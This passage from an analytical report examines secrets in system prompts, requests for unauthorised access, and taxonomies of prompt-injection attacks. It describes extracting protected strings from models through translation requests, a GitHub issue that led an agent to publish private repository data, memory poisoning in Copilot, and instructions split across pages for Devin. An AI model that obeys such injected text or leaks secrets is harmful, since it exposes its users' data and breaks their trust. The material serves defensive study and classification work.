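The four alarms also don't show that system prompts are free of credentials, because a rule can miss real ones. Yang and colleagues found access secrets in 1.6% of the leaked prompts they studied. At that rate, about six of the roughly 370 distinct documents in Patsakis and colleagues' corpus would contain a secret. The corpus may really contain none, since many of its prompts come from large vendors, whereas Yang and colleagues tested applications that customers had built on public platforms. Collectors may also have removed keys before posting the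 files. We can't tell from the four alarms whether either explanation is right or the rule missed about six real keys.

### A protected code that opens nothing

A developer who does put a key in a system prompt usually adds an order not to reveal it. In the Nevan study, Serpa and colleagues tested such orders on 363 models, and an AI agent extracted a random code from 296 of them. Each system prompt contained the same code of 16 letters and digits, with an order never to reveal it in any form, including translations, riddles and games. The sample was every model, after removing duplicates, that accepted and produced text in the catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one connection, as of 6 October 2026.

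A researcher directed the agent, which sent its messages as an ordinary user. Software between the agent and the models blanked out the string in each conversation before returning it, so the agent couldn't carry the answer from one conversation to the next. The software also reported whether each attempt had succeeded. A leak counted only if the exact string appeared in a reply.

Of the 67 models that didn't leak the string, 50 answered but never revealed it, and the researchers discarded 17 that they couldn't test, for example because the model was no longer available. The agent therefore succeeded on 82% of the catalogue, or 86% of the models it could question. Simple requests to translate the instructions into French or reword them in simpler English accounted for 183 of the 296 leaks. French came first in the testing order, so the result doesn't show that it works better than other languages.

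The overall rate understates the progress of the leading models. The 50 that resisted include every GPT-6 model in the catalogue and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Several slightly older models from the same companies, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, leaked the string. Resisting one agent doesn't prove that a model is safe, and the exact-match rule also favoured the models. An attacker could have used a code written with dashes between its characters, but the study would not have counted it as a leak. The study also did not count a partial leak from one of Xiaomi's MiMo models.

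The string opened nothing, which is the most important fact about it for classification. Serpa and colleagues say their result doesn't show whether models would leak real credentials as readily, because a string labelled as a bank password might trigger extra caution. They illustrate the difference with a table that describes the same string in several ways. If the prompt doesn't explain the string, a leak shows only that the model disobeyed its instructions. If the prompt calls it an API key, which software uses to call a service, a thief could run up bills on the owner's account. If the prompt says it opens the customer database, a leak becomes a theft of credentials.

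The table is right about why meaning matters, but a string is a live secret only if some system accepts it, whatever the prompt says about it. A random code in a training exercise opens nothing, even if the developer writes that it opens the customer database. A real key that appears with no explanation is as dangerous as a labelled one in the hands of anyone who works out where to use it. The prompt's description is still useful evidence for a labeller.

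### How many secrets are in public view

The largest counts of exposed secrets come from code, not prompts. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in changes developers published on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. About 1.28 million were for AI services, up 81%. GitGuardian sells secret scanning, so it benefits when the problem looks large. But it filters out strings that look like test or dummy credentials, leaves out repositories with abnormally high numbers, and recalculated earlier years by the same method so that the years are comparable.

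The figures most relevant to AI agents come from configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. A developer who connects an agent to a database lists the connection in one of these files, and sometimes writes the password there too. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025, and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when it found them. The true number of live secrets may be higher, because a scanner can't check every type. GitGuardian partly blames popular setup guides, which often include instructions to put keys directly into these files.

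Most of the 24,008 are better described as secrets that an agent's tools can access than as secrets in prompts, because software reads the configuration file to make the connection and the model usually doesn't need to see the key. They are still hard-coded credentials, and MITRE's entry lists unencrypted passwords in configuration files as an example of the weakness.

Private files are less secure than they seem. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones, and suggests that teams take less care when they don't expect outsiders to look. Biringa and Kul describe how the 2016 theft of data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers began with login details in a private area of GitHub. Hiding a system prompt gives the same false sense of security, and users can also question the model that reads it.

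### A boundary that somebody can test

Embedded credentials have a clearer boundary than injections, jailbreaks or leaked prompts because whether a string is a live secret depends on a fact outside the text that someone can usually check. A database accepts or refuses a key regardless of what the author intended or which model reads the prompt. People who disagree about a string can often settle the question by asking the issuer.

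A string is harder to classify when no such check exists. A labeller who finds a password in a stranger's prompt could try it, but logging in to someone else's account may be unauthorised access. It is better to record the password's status as unknown and warn the owner.

Whether a string is a live secret can also change with time. In research with Google, GitGuardian matched leaked private keys to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Only about 2,600 of those certificates were still valid in September 2025, though leaked keys had compromised more than 4,000 a year. A label of "live" or "revoked" therefore needs a date. Secrets can also stay live for years. Of those GitGuardian confirmed as working in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026.

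GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of working secrets have a low impact, such as keys to test systems with no important data. These are still credentials, so their low impact should affect their severity rating and not whether they meet the definition.

The hardest cases depend on who can read the prompt. Suppose a programmer pastes a personal key into a private session and asks an agent to use it. The prompt contains a live credential, but nobody has gained access without permission. That changes if the session log goes into a public repository, or if an injected instruction makes the agent send the key to a stranger. A labeller should therefore record separately whether a credential is live and whether anyone can read it who shouldn't. The text may help show whether the credential is live, but the labeller has to know where the text has been stored or sent to tell who can read it.

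## Requests for unauthorised access: harmful use or security research

The last paragraph of travel-bot.txt contains a request for help getting into a named person's email account. Unauthorised-access material is any request in a prompt for entry to systems, accounts or data without permission, or any prompt content that provides such entry. The paragraph therefore belongs to this class only if nobody entitled to permit the access has done so. That condition causes most of the difficulty in classifying such material, and the rest arises because people use the name for three different things.

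### Misuse, contraband and a flawed product

A user who asks a model for help breaking into somebody else's computer is misusing the AI product. Any flaw that lets the intruder in is in that computer, and a model that explains how to exploit it is no more defective than a textbook that does the same. If the user needed jailbreak wording to get the answer, a safeguard has also failed, and that failure needs a separate label.

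Other prompts contain the means of unauthorised access, such as a list of stolen streaming accounts, a licence key for paid software or a trick for getting past the limits of a free plan. Someone might paste in the stolen accounts and ask a model to sort them by country. The list is illicit whichever model reads it, and it would do the same harm if posted on a forum. People also trade unauthorised access to AI products. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans paying with stolen payment methods and reselling access to Claude by unauthorised means, including services that route other people's requests through consumer subscriptions.

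A prompt can also make a model retrieve data that its user isn't allowed to see. Suppose a company connects an assistant to its personnel files through an account that can read all of them, and an employee asks what a colleague earns. The question involves no attack technique, and the employee may not know that the answer is confidential. But if the assistant reveals the salary, it has acted as a confused deputy and crossed a boundary that the product should enforce. The company can fix this by having ordinary software check the employee's access rights before the assistant receives a file.

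Only the personnel case is a vulnerability in the AI product. A single prompt can still both break a provider's rules and expose a flaw. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid attempts to extract a model's protected reasoning through unauthorised access, yet the researchers who extracted encrypted reasoning from several companies' models also found a defect.

### Why a prompt can't prove permission

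Computer-misuse law mostly depends on whether access was authorised, not on the technique used. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to seek access to programs or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act similarly covers people who enter a computer without authorisation or go beyond what they were allowed. A *penetration tester*, whom an owner hires to attack a system and report its weaknesses, may type the same commands as a criminal intruder.

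A person's motives don't determine whether their access is authorised. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer took money to look up a number plate in a database he was entitled to search. The US Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Conversely, a well-meaning stranger who breaks into a hospital's network to warn the hospital has no authorisation.

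The difficulty for anyone classifying prompts follows from three premises.

1. Authorisation is a fact about the world. An owner has consented, or has not, to let particular people test particular systems, usually for a limited time.
2. A prompt can assert this fact but cannot prove it. A tester can paste in a contract, but so can a forger. A digital signature helps only if somebody checks it, and the check takes place outside the text. Even then, the sender may not be the person named in the contract, or the owner may have ended it.
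3. An intruder can copy anything that a tester can write.

A hired tester and an intruder can send identical requests, and a model that has only the text of the request must treat both people the same way.

Intruders often reveal in their prompts that they lack permission. Someone who asks how to read a partner's messages without the partner noticing has more or less admitted to lacking consent. It is much easier to tell from a prompt that a user lacks permission than that they have it. Filters can make good use of such admissions, but they catch only careless people this way. When OpenAI investigated a group that was using its models for Korean-language malware, it found that many of the requests could have come from legitimate developers. They concerned debugging, cryptography and browser extensions, and one was for a sample privacy policy. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) linked other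 accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the company had seen evidence outside the prompts, which the users had posted in a Telegram channel, of their activities.

Providers must therefore choose a rule for everyone who sends the same words. Suppose that a share h of them are authorised, that helping an authorised person does good worth b, and that helping an unauthorised person does harm worth c. Helping everyone is better than refusing everyone when

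h × b > (1 − h) × c

If 99 senders in 100 are authorised, helping is worthwhile unless one intruder does more than 99 times as much harm as one tester does good. That is unlikely for a routine code review but quite possible for a tool that could shut down a power grid. Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but a provider can estimate the possible harm from the request and can raise the share of authorised senders by controlling who may ask. The usual proposals for deciding which requests to allow use one of these two methods.

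### When the request names a target

One proposal is to judge a request by how specific its target is, since this gives a labeller some indication of how soon harm could follow. Any student might ask how attackers guess passwords, but a request to guess the password to a named person's account is one step from unauthorised access.

Whether a request names a target is a poor guide to permission, though. A penetration tester's contract normally lists the exact systems to attack, so authorised requests are often the most specific. But some of the most dangerous requests name no target. Anthropic bans unauthorised tools for compromising many systems, and someone who writes a self-spreading program may not care whose computers it reaches.

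When a prompt names a target, someone can check whether the requester controls it. For example, a testing service could ask a customer to prove control of a website by placing a code on it before the scan. The proof would come from the website, and the prompt would only identify which site to check.

### Code that runs and knowledge that doesn't

Another proposal is to classify requests by whether the model's answer would be code that runs. A program that records a victim's keystrokes is ready to use, while someone who reads an explanation of such programs would still have to write one. Young and Moody (2026) built a collection of prompts around this distinction in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*. They argued that a single refusal rate is misleading if it mixes the two kinds of request, because a model might refuse to write malware but explain it freely, or do the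 reverse.

They began with 17,175 prompts from four public collections. RMCBench contains requests for 11 kinds of malware. They kept 320 requests from MalwareBench and left out thousands of versions reworded as jailbreaks. They searched CySecBench for phrases such as "write" or "create a script", which reduced it from 12,662 prompts to 1,820. The fourth source was a set of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, which isn't limited to computing.

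Five models then classified the remaining 3,133 prompts: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next. Each received the same instructions with eight worked examples and answered with one word, CODE or KNOWLEDGE. A label needed three of the five votes. After a final check on length and quality, Young and Moody kept 1,554 code requests and 388 knowledge requests.

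| Source | Prompts judged | Labelled code | Labelled knowledge | Kept as code | Kept as knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMCBench | 473 | 473 | 0 | 473 | 0 |
| MalwareBench | 320 | 320 | 0 | 320 | 0 |
| CySecBench | 1,820 | 695 | 1,125 | 632 | 0 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 130 | 390 | 129 | 388 |
| Total | 3,133 | 1,618 | 1,515 | 1,554 | 388 |

All 388 knowledge requests come from AdvBench, while most of the code requests come from the collections about malware and hacking. The paper's title calls the knowledge "security knowledge", but two of the four examples of knowledge in the judges' instructions concern a terrorist attack and insider trading. If a model refuses knowledge requests and code requests at different rates, the difference in subject could be the reason.

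The five judges agreed well. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.876 on the 2,488 prompts for which all five gave a valid answer. The judges were unanimous on 2,170 of these prompts (69.3% of the whole pool), split four to one on 194, and split three to two on 124.

Most of the disagreement was over CySecBench, where kappa was 0.775, compared with 0.942 for AdvBench. Many CySecBench prompts use verbs such as "design" and "implement", which can mean writing a program or describing one. Judges also differed in how readily they labelled prompts as code. Qwen3-Coder-Next gave that label to 1,853 prompts and GLM-5 to only 1,467, although both answered almost every time.

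Young and Moody report that every prompt got three votes, but their breakdown contradicts this. Two judges failed to answer on 98 prompts, and on some of these the winning label had only two votes. Their follow-up, *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026), counts all 98 as ambiguous.

The follow-up extended the collection to 6,675 prompts from eight sources, and kappa fell to 0.767. One prompt asked for a method of disguising what a program does. Three judges called it a request for knowledge and two called it a request for code. Another prompt asked for a video game that rewards violence against minorities. Two judges chose each label, and the fifth model's provider blocked the question.

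The new panel gave the same label as the old one on 94.45% of the 3,133 original prompts. This is weaker evidence that the distinction is real than Young and Moody claim. They treat it as strong because they say the panels had no judge in common, but Qwen3-Coder-Next is on both lists, and GLM-5.1 is a newer version of GLM-5. The match is still impressive, since the other three of the five judges were entirely new. No human labels were available to check either panel.

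Even a perfect label of this kind would identify the type of output requested, but not whether the requester had permission. The larger collection includes 1,995 prompts from ASTRA, which disguises malicious requests as penetration tests, compliance audits or security research. The judges labelled 1,993 of them as code, and should also label a real tester's request as code. ASTRA includes a note explaining the harmful intent behind each prompt, but a provider would not have that note if a stranger sent the same prompt.

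Whether code would run is therefore mainly a guide to severity, and an imperfect one. A client may want proof that a flaw is exploitable, which often means working code, while an intruder may need only an explanation. Young and Moody acknowledge that a user can also turn a request for knowledge into a request for code over several messages.

### What the laboratories forbid

The leading companies include authorisation in their rules, although they can't tell from a prompt whether a user has it. Anthropic added a section on compromising computer systems to its policy in September 2025. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, dates the current version to 12 November 2026. The section now lists eight prohibited activities. Six explicitly depend on authorisation, including finding or exploiting vulnerabilities "without authorization of the system owner". The other two, creating malware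 and carrying out denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a service so that nobody can use it), have no such condition.

An exception covers the whole section. Anthropic permits security research, testing and tool development on systems that users own or operate, or with the owner's authorisation. It also permits work within an authorised *bug bounty* (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) or a published disclosure policy. The activity must be legal. Anthropic adds that a blocked answer doesn't by itself mean that the user has broken the policy.

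OpenAI's policies, in force since 20 November 2026, are shorter. They prohibit "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property" and "unsolicited safety testing", which they don't define. A fuller rule for customers in OpenAI's programme for security professionals defines cyber abuse to include dual-use activity "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization", much like the American law. The rule also covers authorised activity with malicious intent, so an officer like the one in *Van Buren* could break it without breaking that law.

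Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bans compromising the security of Google's or anyone else's services, including by producing content that facilitates phishing or malware. According to Search Engine Journal, Google allows some exceptions.

### Checking the person instead of the prompt

Providers can also verify who is asking. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could be part of a responsible repair or the first step of an attack, so restrictions based on the request alone had got in the way of honest work. OpenAI's Daybreak programme and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* both relax some safeguards for approved users.

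| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
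| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations and governments | Code review, malware analysis, incident response |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Business and enterprise organisations | Advanced authorised assessments, vulnerability research |

Anthropic requires more evidence for riskier access. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID and describes their security work. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can qualify with a professional accreditation or recent credit for a CVE. A smaller firm without either needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and a recent example of its work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with stated malicious intent at every tier.

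OpenAI restricts its most specialised model further. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that only a few approved customers will get the model at first, because of fears that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* (November 2026), the model finds and confirms exploitable flaws, and OpenAI trained it to stay within the scope that researchers set. That training should stop an agent from straying into a neighbouring system, but it offers no protection if the user lies about the scope.

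Verifying identity has the same limitation. A verified tester may attack a system the contract doesn't cover, and a thief may take over the tester's account. To guard against account theft, OpenAI requires individual users to set up a physical security key. It also states that approval does not authorise anyone to test systems without permission. Anthropic asks companies and governments that test their own systems to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, but this confirmation is also an assertion.

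The assertion is more credible because it now comes from a known organisation that can lose its access. Anthropic also requires most participants to let it retain their data, which helps it investigate misuse. Verification therefore raises the share of authorised senders and makes lying riskier, but it does not establish permission for any particular target.

It also excludes some honest people. An independent researcher can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access or for Daybreak Red, even to test equipment they own. Anthropic warns that approved users may still have legitimate work blocked. Both problems result from relying on a profession's credentials, even though any owner can give permission.

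### A contest, a published flaw and a lost password

In a **capture-the-flag contest**, organisers set up deliberately weak machines, and players break in to find a hidden piece of text. A player might ask a model for a script to take control of one. The judges in the prompt bank would probably label the request as code, and the organisers have authorised the attack. But an intruder could describe a hospital's server as a contest machine. Anyone labelling the prompt without further evidence should record that its author claims to be in a contest, and mark the authorisation as unknown. An agent could also check the machine's address against the organisers' list. Even a real player isn't authorised to attack the scoring computer unless the rules allow it.

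**A question about a published flaw** may need no authorisation. Someone who asks how EchoLeak got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot wants an explanation, not access to a system. Asking for working exploit code is more serious, but the purpose is still unclear. An administrator may want to confirm that a repair works, while a criminal may be looking for companies that haven't installed it. Anthropic's generally available models can help repair known flaws, but users may need verification to test whether an exploit works.

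Bypassing an email account's login would be unauthorised under Anthropic's wording even if the request in travel-bot.txt came from the account's real owner, who, when locked out, seems to have the best claim to help. The owner of an account doesn't own the system that holds it. The email company runs the computers and decides how people may log in.

A model can still explain the company's official recovery process, whether the user is the owner or a stalker, because the company will verify ownership. The model should not help someone guess the answers to another person's security questions, since that would defeat the check.

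A request for help with a forgotten laptop password is harder to judge, because the person asking may own the laptop or may be a thief telling the same story. One answer is to explain how to erase the laptop and set it up again, which gives the owner a working machine without giving a thief the data on it.

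## How taxonomies of prompt attacks are built

A taxonomy is a set of categories with rules for assigning items to them. Developers need categories finer than "prompt injection" to work out which defence would stop an attack, and researchers need them to tell whether two collections contain the same sorts of attack. Nearly every group of researchers has written its own taxonomy. Damianakis and Psounis surveyed more than twenty public datasets of injections and found no standard set of categories. Some datasets only mark each text as an attack or not, while others describe the technique in free text. Even individual attacks lack fixed names. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, found 29 names across 376 papers for GCG, an automated search for strings of characters that defeat a model's safety training.

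### A planted issue on GitHub

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on AI agents that use GitHub's MCP server, a program that lets an agent read a user's public and private repositories and propose changes to them. Anyone can file an issue, usually a bug report, in a public repository.

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison credits the attack to Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner. In a GitHub issue, they praised a project, complained that too few people had heard of its author, and asked for a write-up based on all the author's repositories. When the author told an agent to deal with the issue, the agent also read the private repositories and published information from them in a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could see.

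The server's code had no bug. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the discoverers called the problem architectural. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server works through the user's account, so the agent could access both the private and the public repository. Users can prevent the attack by checking each action before approving it, but the discoverers suspected that many choose "always allow".

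### What to sort, and by what

A taxonomy's *axis* is the property it sorts by. The GitHub attack has a different description on each of the usual axes:

- Route of delivery: a public issue, which the agent read through a tool.
- Goal: private information.
- Construction: plain requests, with a flattering reason for granting them.
- Victim: the owner of the repositories, who was also the agent's user.
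- Damage: a loss of confidentiality.
- Stage: entry when the agent read the issue, theft when it opened the pull request.

All six descriptions are correct, so a list that includes both "indirect injection" (a route) and "data theft" (a goal) has two right answers for this attack. Annotators need either permission to apply both labels or a rule for choosing between them.

The next choice is what to classify. Damianakis and Psounis label the attacker's text alone, while Chang and colleagues label it together with the user's task and the system. Iyer and colleagues label named techniques from research papers. These choices produce different counts because one technique can appear in thousands of texts.

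Researchers can also build a taxonomy from the top down or from the bottom up. A top-down taxonomy derives its categories from a theory of how attacks work, so it can include attacks that nobody has tried yet, but it is only as good as the theory. A bottom-up taxonomy groups examples that people have already collected, so it stays closer to the evidence but leaves out any kind of attack missing from the collection.

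Finally, the designers must decide whether an item can have several labels. Hong and colleagues, who sorted 272 studies of jailbreaks and defences, gave each method every label that applied. They contrast this with another survey that assigned each overlapping method to its dominant mechanism. Exclusive labels make totals easy to read, because the shares add up to 100%, but they hide how an attack's parts work together, which is most of what makes the GitHub attack interesting.

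### Six parts of an injected text

Damianakis and Psounis classify attacks only by how they are constructed, and they worked from the top down. For example, an attacker might want an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address. If the request stays the same, what else in the text could the attacker change to get the model to comply?

One taxonomy describes a model's handling of an instruction as six decisions. The model reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against other instructions, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request within a situation, and chooses the form of its response. This simplified account describes the model's behaviour, not its internal workings. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and each part corresponds to one class in the taxonomy.

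The table gives the share of attacks in each class for thirteen benchmarks (standard sets of test cases) and for LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant that had working defences.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmarks | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself, such as by cancelling earlier ones | 99.2% | 98.5% |
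| Structural spoofing | The apparent source, with fake role labels or tool results | 35.3% | 75.6% |
| Obfuscation | How readable the text is, with codes or translation | 5.4% | 68.7% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply, such as a claim of authority | 29.5% | 66.6% |
| Scenario framing | The situation, such as a role or a fictional world | 13.6% | 4.3% |
| Output coercion | The form of the response, such as a ban on refusing | 8.4% | 11.8% |

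An attack can belong to several classes. Short rules settle the borderline cases, mostly by identifying which part of the text has changed. An attacker who claims to be an administrator in an ordinary sentence is using social engineering, but the same claim in a fake system message is structural spoofing. Pretending to have a certain job is also social engineering, while telling the model to play a character is scenario framing.

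The figures come from a corpus that Damianakis and Psounis built by merging twenty public datasets. They started with 868,374 records, removed exact duplicates (nearly half the total) and kept 444,498 attack instructions. About 94% of these come from contests and online games, and some of those submissions aren't attacks. In the two contests with recorded outcomes, only 2.2% of distinct submissions achieved their objective. The corpus is therefore a good record of what people try when invited to attack a model, but weaker evidence of what criminals do.

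Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 8,663 attack templates from the corpus, quoting the words that justified each label. Damianakis then labelled 300 of them without seeing the model's labels. The two chose exactly the same classes for 87.3% of those 300 templates. The six classes divide into 34 techniques, and the two chose exactly the same set of techniques for only 56%. The check can't show whether other people would choose the same labels, because the only human labeller was one of the taxonomy's two authors.

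Contest attacks combine more methods than benchmark attacks. Adding up the shares in each column gives an average of 3.3 classes per contest attack and 1.9 per benchmark attack. Damianakis and Psounis describe attacks as shallow combinations because 77% of benchmark attacks use only one or two classes, but only 23% of contest attacks do. Contestants, who faced a live defence, were also far more likely to disguise their text or its source. A developer who tests a defence only on these benchmarks may therefore overestimate how well it works. However, the contrast rests on a single contest, and the sample over-represents submissions that got the assistant to send an email.

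### Nine questions about the setting

Chang and colleagues chose their categories by asking what a defender needs to know. They kept a dimension only if no other dimension fully captured the same distinction and if changing its label affected whether a defence could work, what it had to observe or what it had to assume. This left nine dimensions, each with two possible labels. They also published labels for six real attacks, including the one on GitHub.

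| Dimension | Possible labels | GitHub attack |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Untrusted or trusted | Untrusted |
| Fragmentation | One piece of text or several | One |
| Visibility | Visible to the user or hidden | Visible |
| Interpretability | Readable as it stands or in need of decoding | Readable |
| Conditionality | Unconditional or conditional | Unconditional |
| Agent's stored state | Unchanged or changed | Unchanged |
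| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task or related | Related |
| Intended effect | Different actions or only different content | Different actions |
| User's original task | Disrupted or preserved | Preserved |

An attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot shows why a dimension such as stored state matters. A document about Albert Einstein made Copilot write the summary the user wanted and then ask whether it was helpful. When the user answered, Copilot saved a malicious rule in its memory that affected later conversations. A defence that restricts untrusted documents could have limited what the original file did, but the agent would later read the saved rule as part of its trusted memory. Stopping the saved rule requires controls on what the agent may store.

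In another case, an attacker split the instructions for the coding agent Devin across two web pages. The first made Devin serve its files on a local web server, and the second made it open that server to the internet. A filter that checked each page separately could miss the attack, because neither page contained all of it.

The two taxonomies can classify the same trick differently. An attacker hid instructions in a guidance file for Claude by writing them in invisible Unicode characters. Damianakis and Psounis classify such characters as obfuscation, a property of the text. Chang and colleagues call the instructions hidden but readable, because a person could understand them once software revealed them. A security team that relies on human reviewers may find the second description more useful, since it shows that the reviewers need a tool that displays hidden text rather than a translator.

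The argument for each dimension is mostly about how defences work, but the 40 new cases on which Chang and colleagues tested defences also provide some evidence. A model produced these by rewriting attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark to be conditional, related to the user's task and aimed only at content. None of the originals succeeded against the undefended agent, but seven of the rewritten versions did. This is good evidence that the original set missed something, but all three properties changed at once, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

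### What the benchmarks leave out

A taxonomy can reveal which attacks nobody is testing. Chang and colleagues applied theirs, which has nine dimensions with two labels each, to nine benchmarks chosen for variety. The labels combine in 2⁹ = 512 ways, too many to test thoroughly, so the researchers looked at pairs of labels from different dimensions. There are 144 such pairs (36 pairs of dimensions with four label combinations each), and the benchmarks together missed 19 of them, or 13.2%.

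That figure overstates the coverage. The benchmarks missed 15 of the 36 combinations that pair two of the less common labels, such as a hidden instruction that also changes the agent's memory, but only four of the other 108. A combination also counts as tested if even one benchmark includes a single case of it.

Large benchmarks can still have narrow coverage. LLMail-Inject contains 208,095 different attack texts, but they all belong to four scenarios, which define the attacker's goal and the attack's intended effect on the assistant.

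Iyer and colleagues used a much larger taxonomy to audit benchmarks. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 papers in a database run by the security company Promptfoo. After merging different names for the same attack, they had 2,521 groups, which software then assigned to a hierarchy with 507 types at its lowest level. The taxonomy was only partly extracted from the literature, although the paper describes it that way, because the researchers designed the hierarchy themselves and wrote 106 of the types from their own reasoning about possible threats.

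For the audit, they arranged the types in a grid. The four rows are the attacker's goals: bypassing safety training, hijacking a system or its tools, stealing information and disrupting a service. The six columns group attacks by the defence they get around. For example, a disguised request belongs under obfuscation because it gets past filters, and a planted document belongs under indirect injection because it crosses a boundary between trusted and untrusted data.

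HarmBench, a collection of jailbreak tests, covers four of the 24 cells, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test agents, cover two more. Three other jailbreak benchmarks cover no additional cells. None of the six benchmarks includes attacks that disrupt a service, although one published attack made a model produce 46 times as many tokens as usual, which could be expensive.

The paper's headline result is that the three main benchmarks cover at most 25% of the grid and have no cells in common. The second claim is wrong, since the paper itself puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells. The 25% figure treats every cell as equal, but the six covered cells contain 409 of the 507 types, or 81%. Iyer and colleagues reply that counting types measures how much attention researchers have paid to an attack, not how dangerous it is. That is fair, but counting cells doesn't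 measure danger either. The lack of tests for service disruption is a stronger finding because it holds whether one counts cells or types.

A benchmark's measured coverage depends partly on the taxonomy used. AgentDojo covers four of the six classes in Damianakis and Psounis's taxonomy but only two of the 24 cells in Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy.

### Security as one kind of mistake

In *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) classify mainly developers' mistakes, and attackers play only a small part. They worked from the bottom up, searching research papers and companies' guidelines for ways that prompts fail. They sorted the failures into six groups: specification and intent, input and content, structure and formatting, context and memory, performance and efficiency, and maintainability and engineering.

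Most of the 27 types of defect have nothing to do with security, such as an instruction too vague to follow ("Make it better") or a needlessly long prompt. Prompt injection comes under the input and content category, along with factual errors. A prompt that exposes an API key comes under maintainability, as a gap in security review.

This arrangement suits a developer who has to fix the prompt whatever caused the failure. It also draws attention to mistakes that make attacks easier. For example, Tian and colleagues count it as a formatting defect when a developer puts the system's rules and the user's words in one undivided block, but this can also let the user's instructions override the rules.

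The categories overlap more than the paper suggests. A single injection could count as malicious input, poor separation of roles and a gap in security review, although Tian and colleagues aimed for distinct categories. They refined the list through workshops and peer review, but they don't report how often different readers would assign the same defect to the same category. They recommend dating each version of the taxonomy and recording which models it applies to, because a defect in a prompt for one model may be harmless with another.

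### Lists made by institutions

Developers are more likely to meet an institution's list than a research taxonomy. OWASP's list of the ten main risks comes from a volunteer community. OWASP (2026) says that hundreds of experts contributed to the latest edition, which links its entries to categories from NIST, MITRE ATLAS and CWE. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

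1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

Prompt injection ranked first again, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that relatively few incidents of it have been recorded. It ranked first partly because the practitioners' vote counts three times as much as incident data. If both scores run from 0 to 1, a risk with a vote score of 1 and no incidents would score 0.75 overall. A risk with an incident score of 1 would need a vote score above two-thirds to beat it.

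The list also mixes causes with consequences. Prompt injection is a method of attack, disclosure is a result, and excessive agency means an agent has more power than its job requires. All three apply to the GitHub attack. If analysts file such cases under disclosure or agency, their records will undercount injections.

NIST's current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, published in March 2025, sorts them by the attacker's goals and capabilities. It covers many kinds of machine learning besides language models. MITRE's public database, ATLAS, pairs the attacker's aims at each stage, called tactics, with the techniques used to achieve them. Neither ranks its entries by importance.

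MITRE can update ATLAS quickly. The August 2026 release contains case studies of attacks that outside companies discovered, including one on an agent called OpenClaw. MITRE created that entry on 6 February 2026, three days after the date it gives for the incident. But it took more than a year to add an earlier case involving Slack's AI assistant.

Damianakis and Psounis found that these institutions' categories have little in common beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection. Three-quarters of the attacks in the LLMail-Inject sample used structural spoofing, which has a category in ATLAS but not in NIST's or OWASP's taxonomy.

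### The GitHub attack under seven schemes

Only Chang and colleagues have published labels for the GitHub attack. The other labels in the table come from applying each scheme's rules to the facts Invariant Labs disclosed.

| Scheme | Label | Facts it preserves | Facts it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damianakis and Psounis | Instruction manipulation and social engineering | The text combined requests with a reason for granting them | Where the text was and what it stole |
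| Chang and colleagues | The nine labels given earlier | The user's task, the visible text and the unwanted actions | The flattering reason and the kind of data |
| Iyer and colleagues | Indirect injection, for either hijacking or theft of information | The text came from outside, and the agent acted on it | The wording and the user's task |
| Tian and colleagues | Malicious prompt injection | Untrusted input changed the agent's behaviour | The attacker's goal |
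| OWASP, 2026 | Prompt injection, disclosure and excessive agency | Private data leaked, and the agent had too much power | The wording and the user's task |
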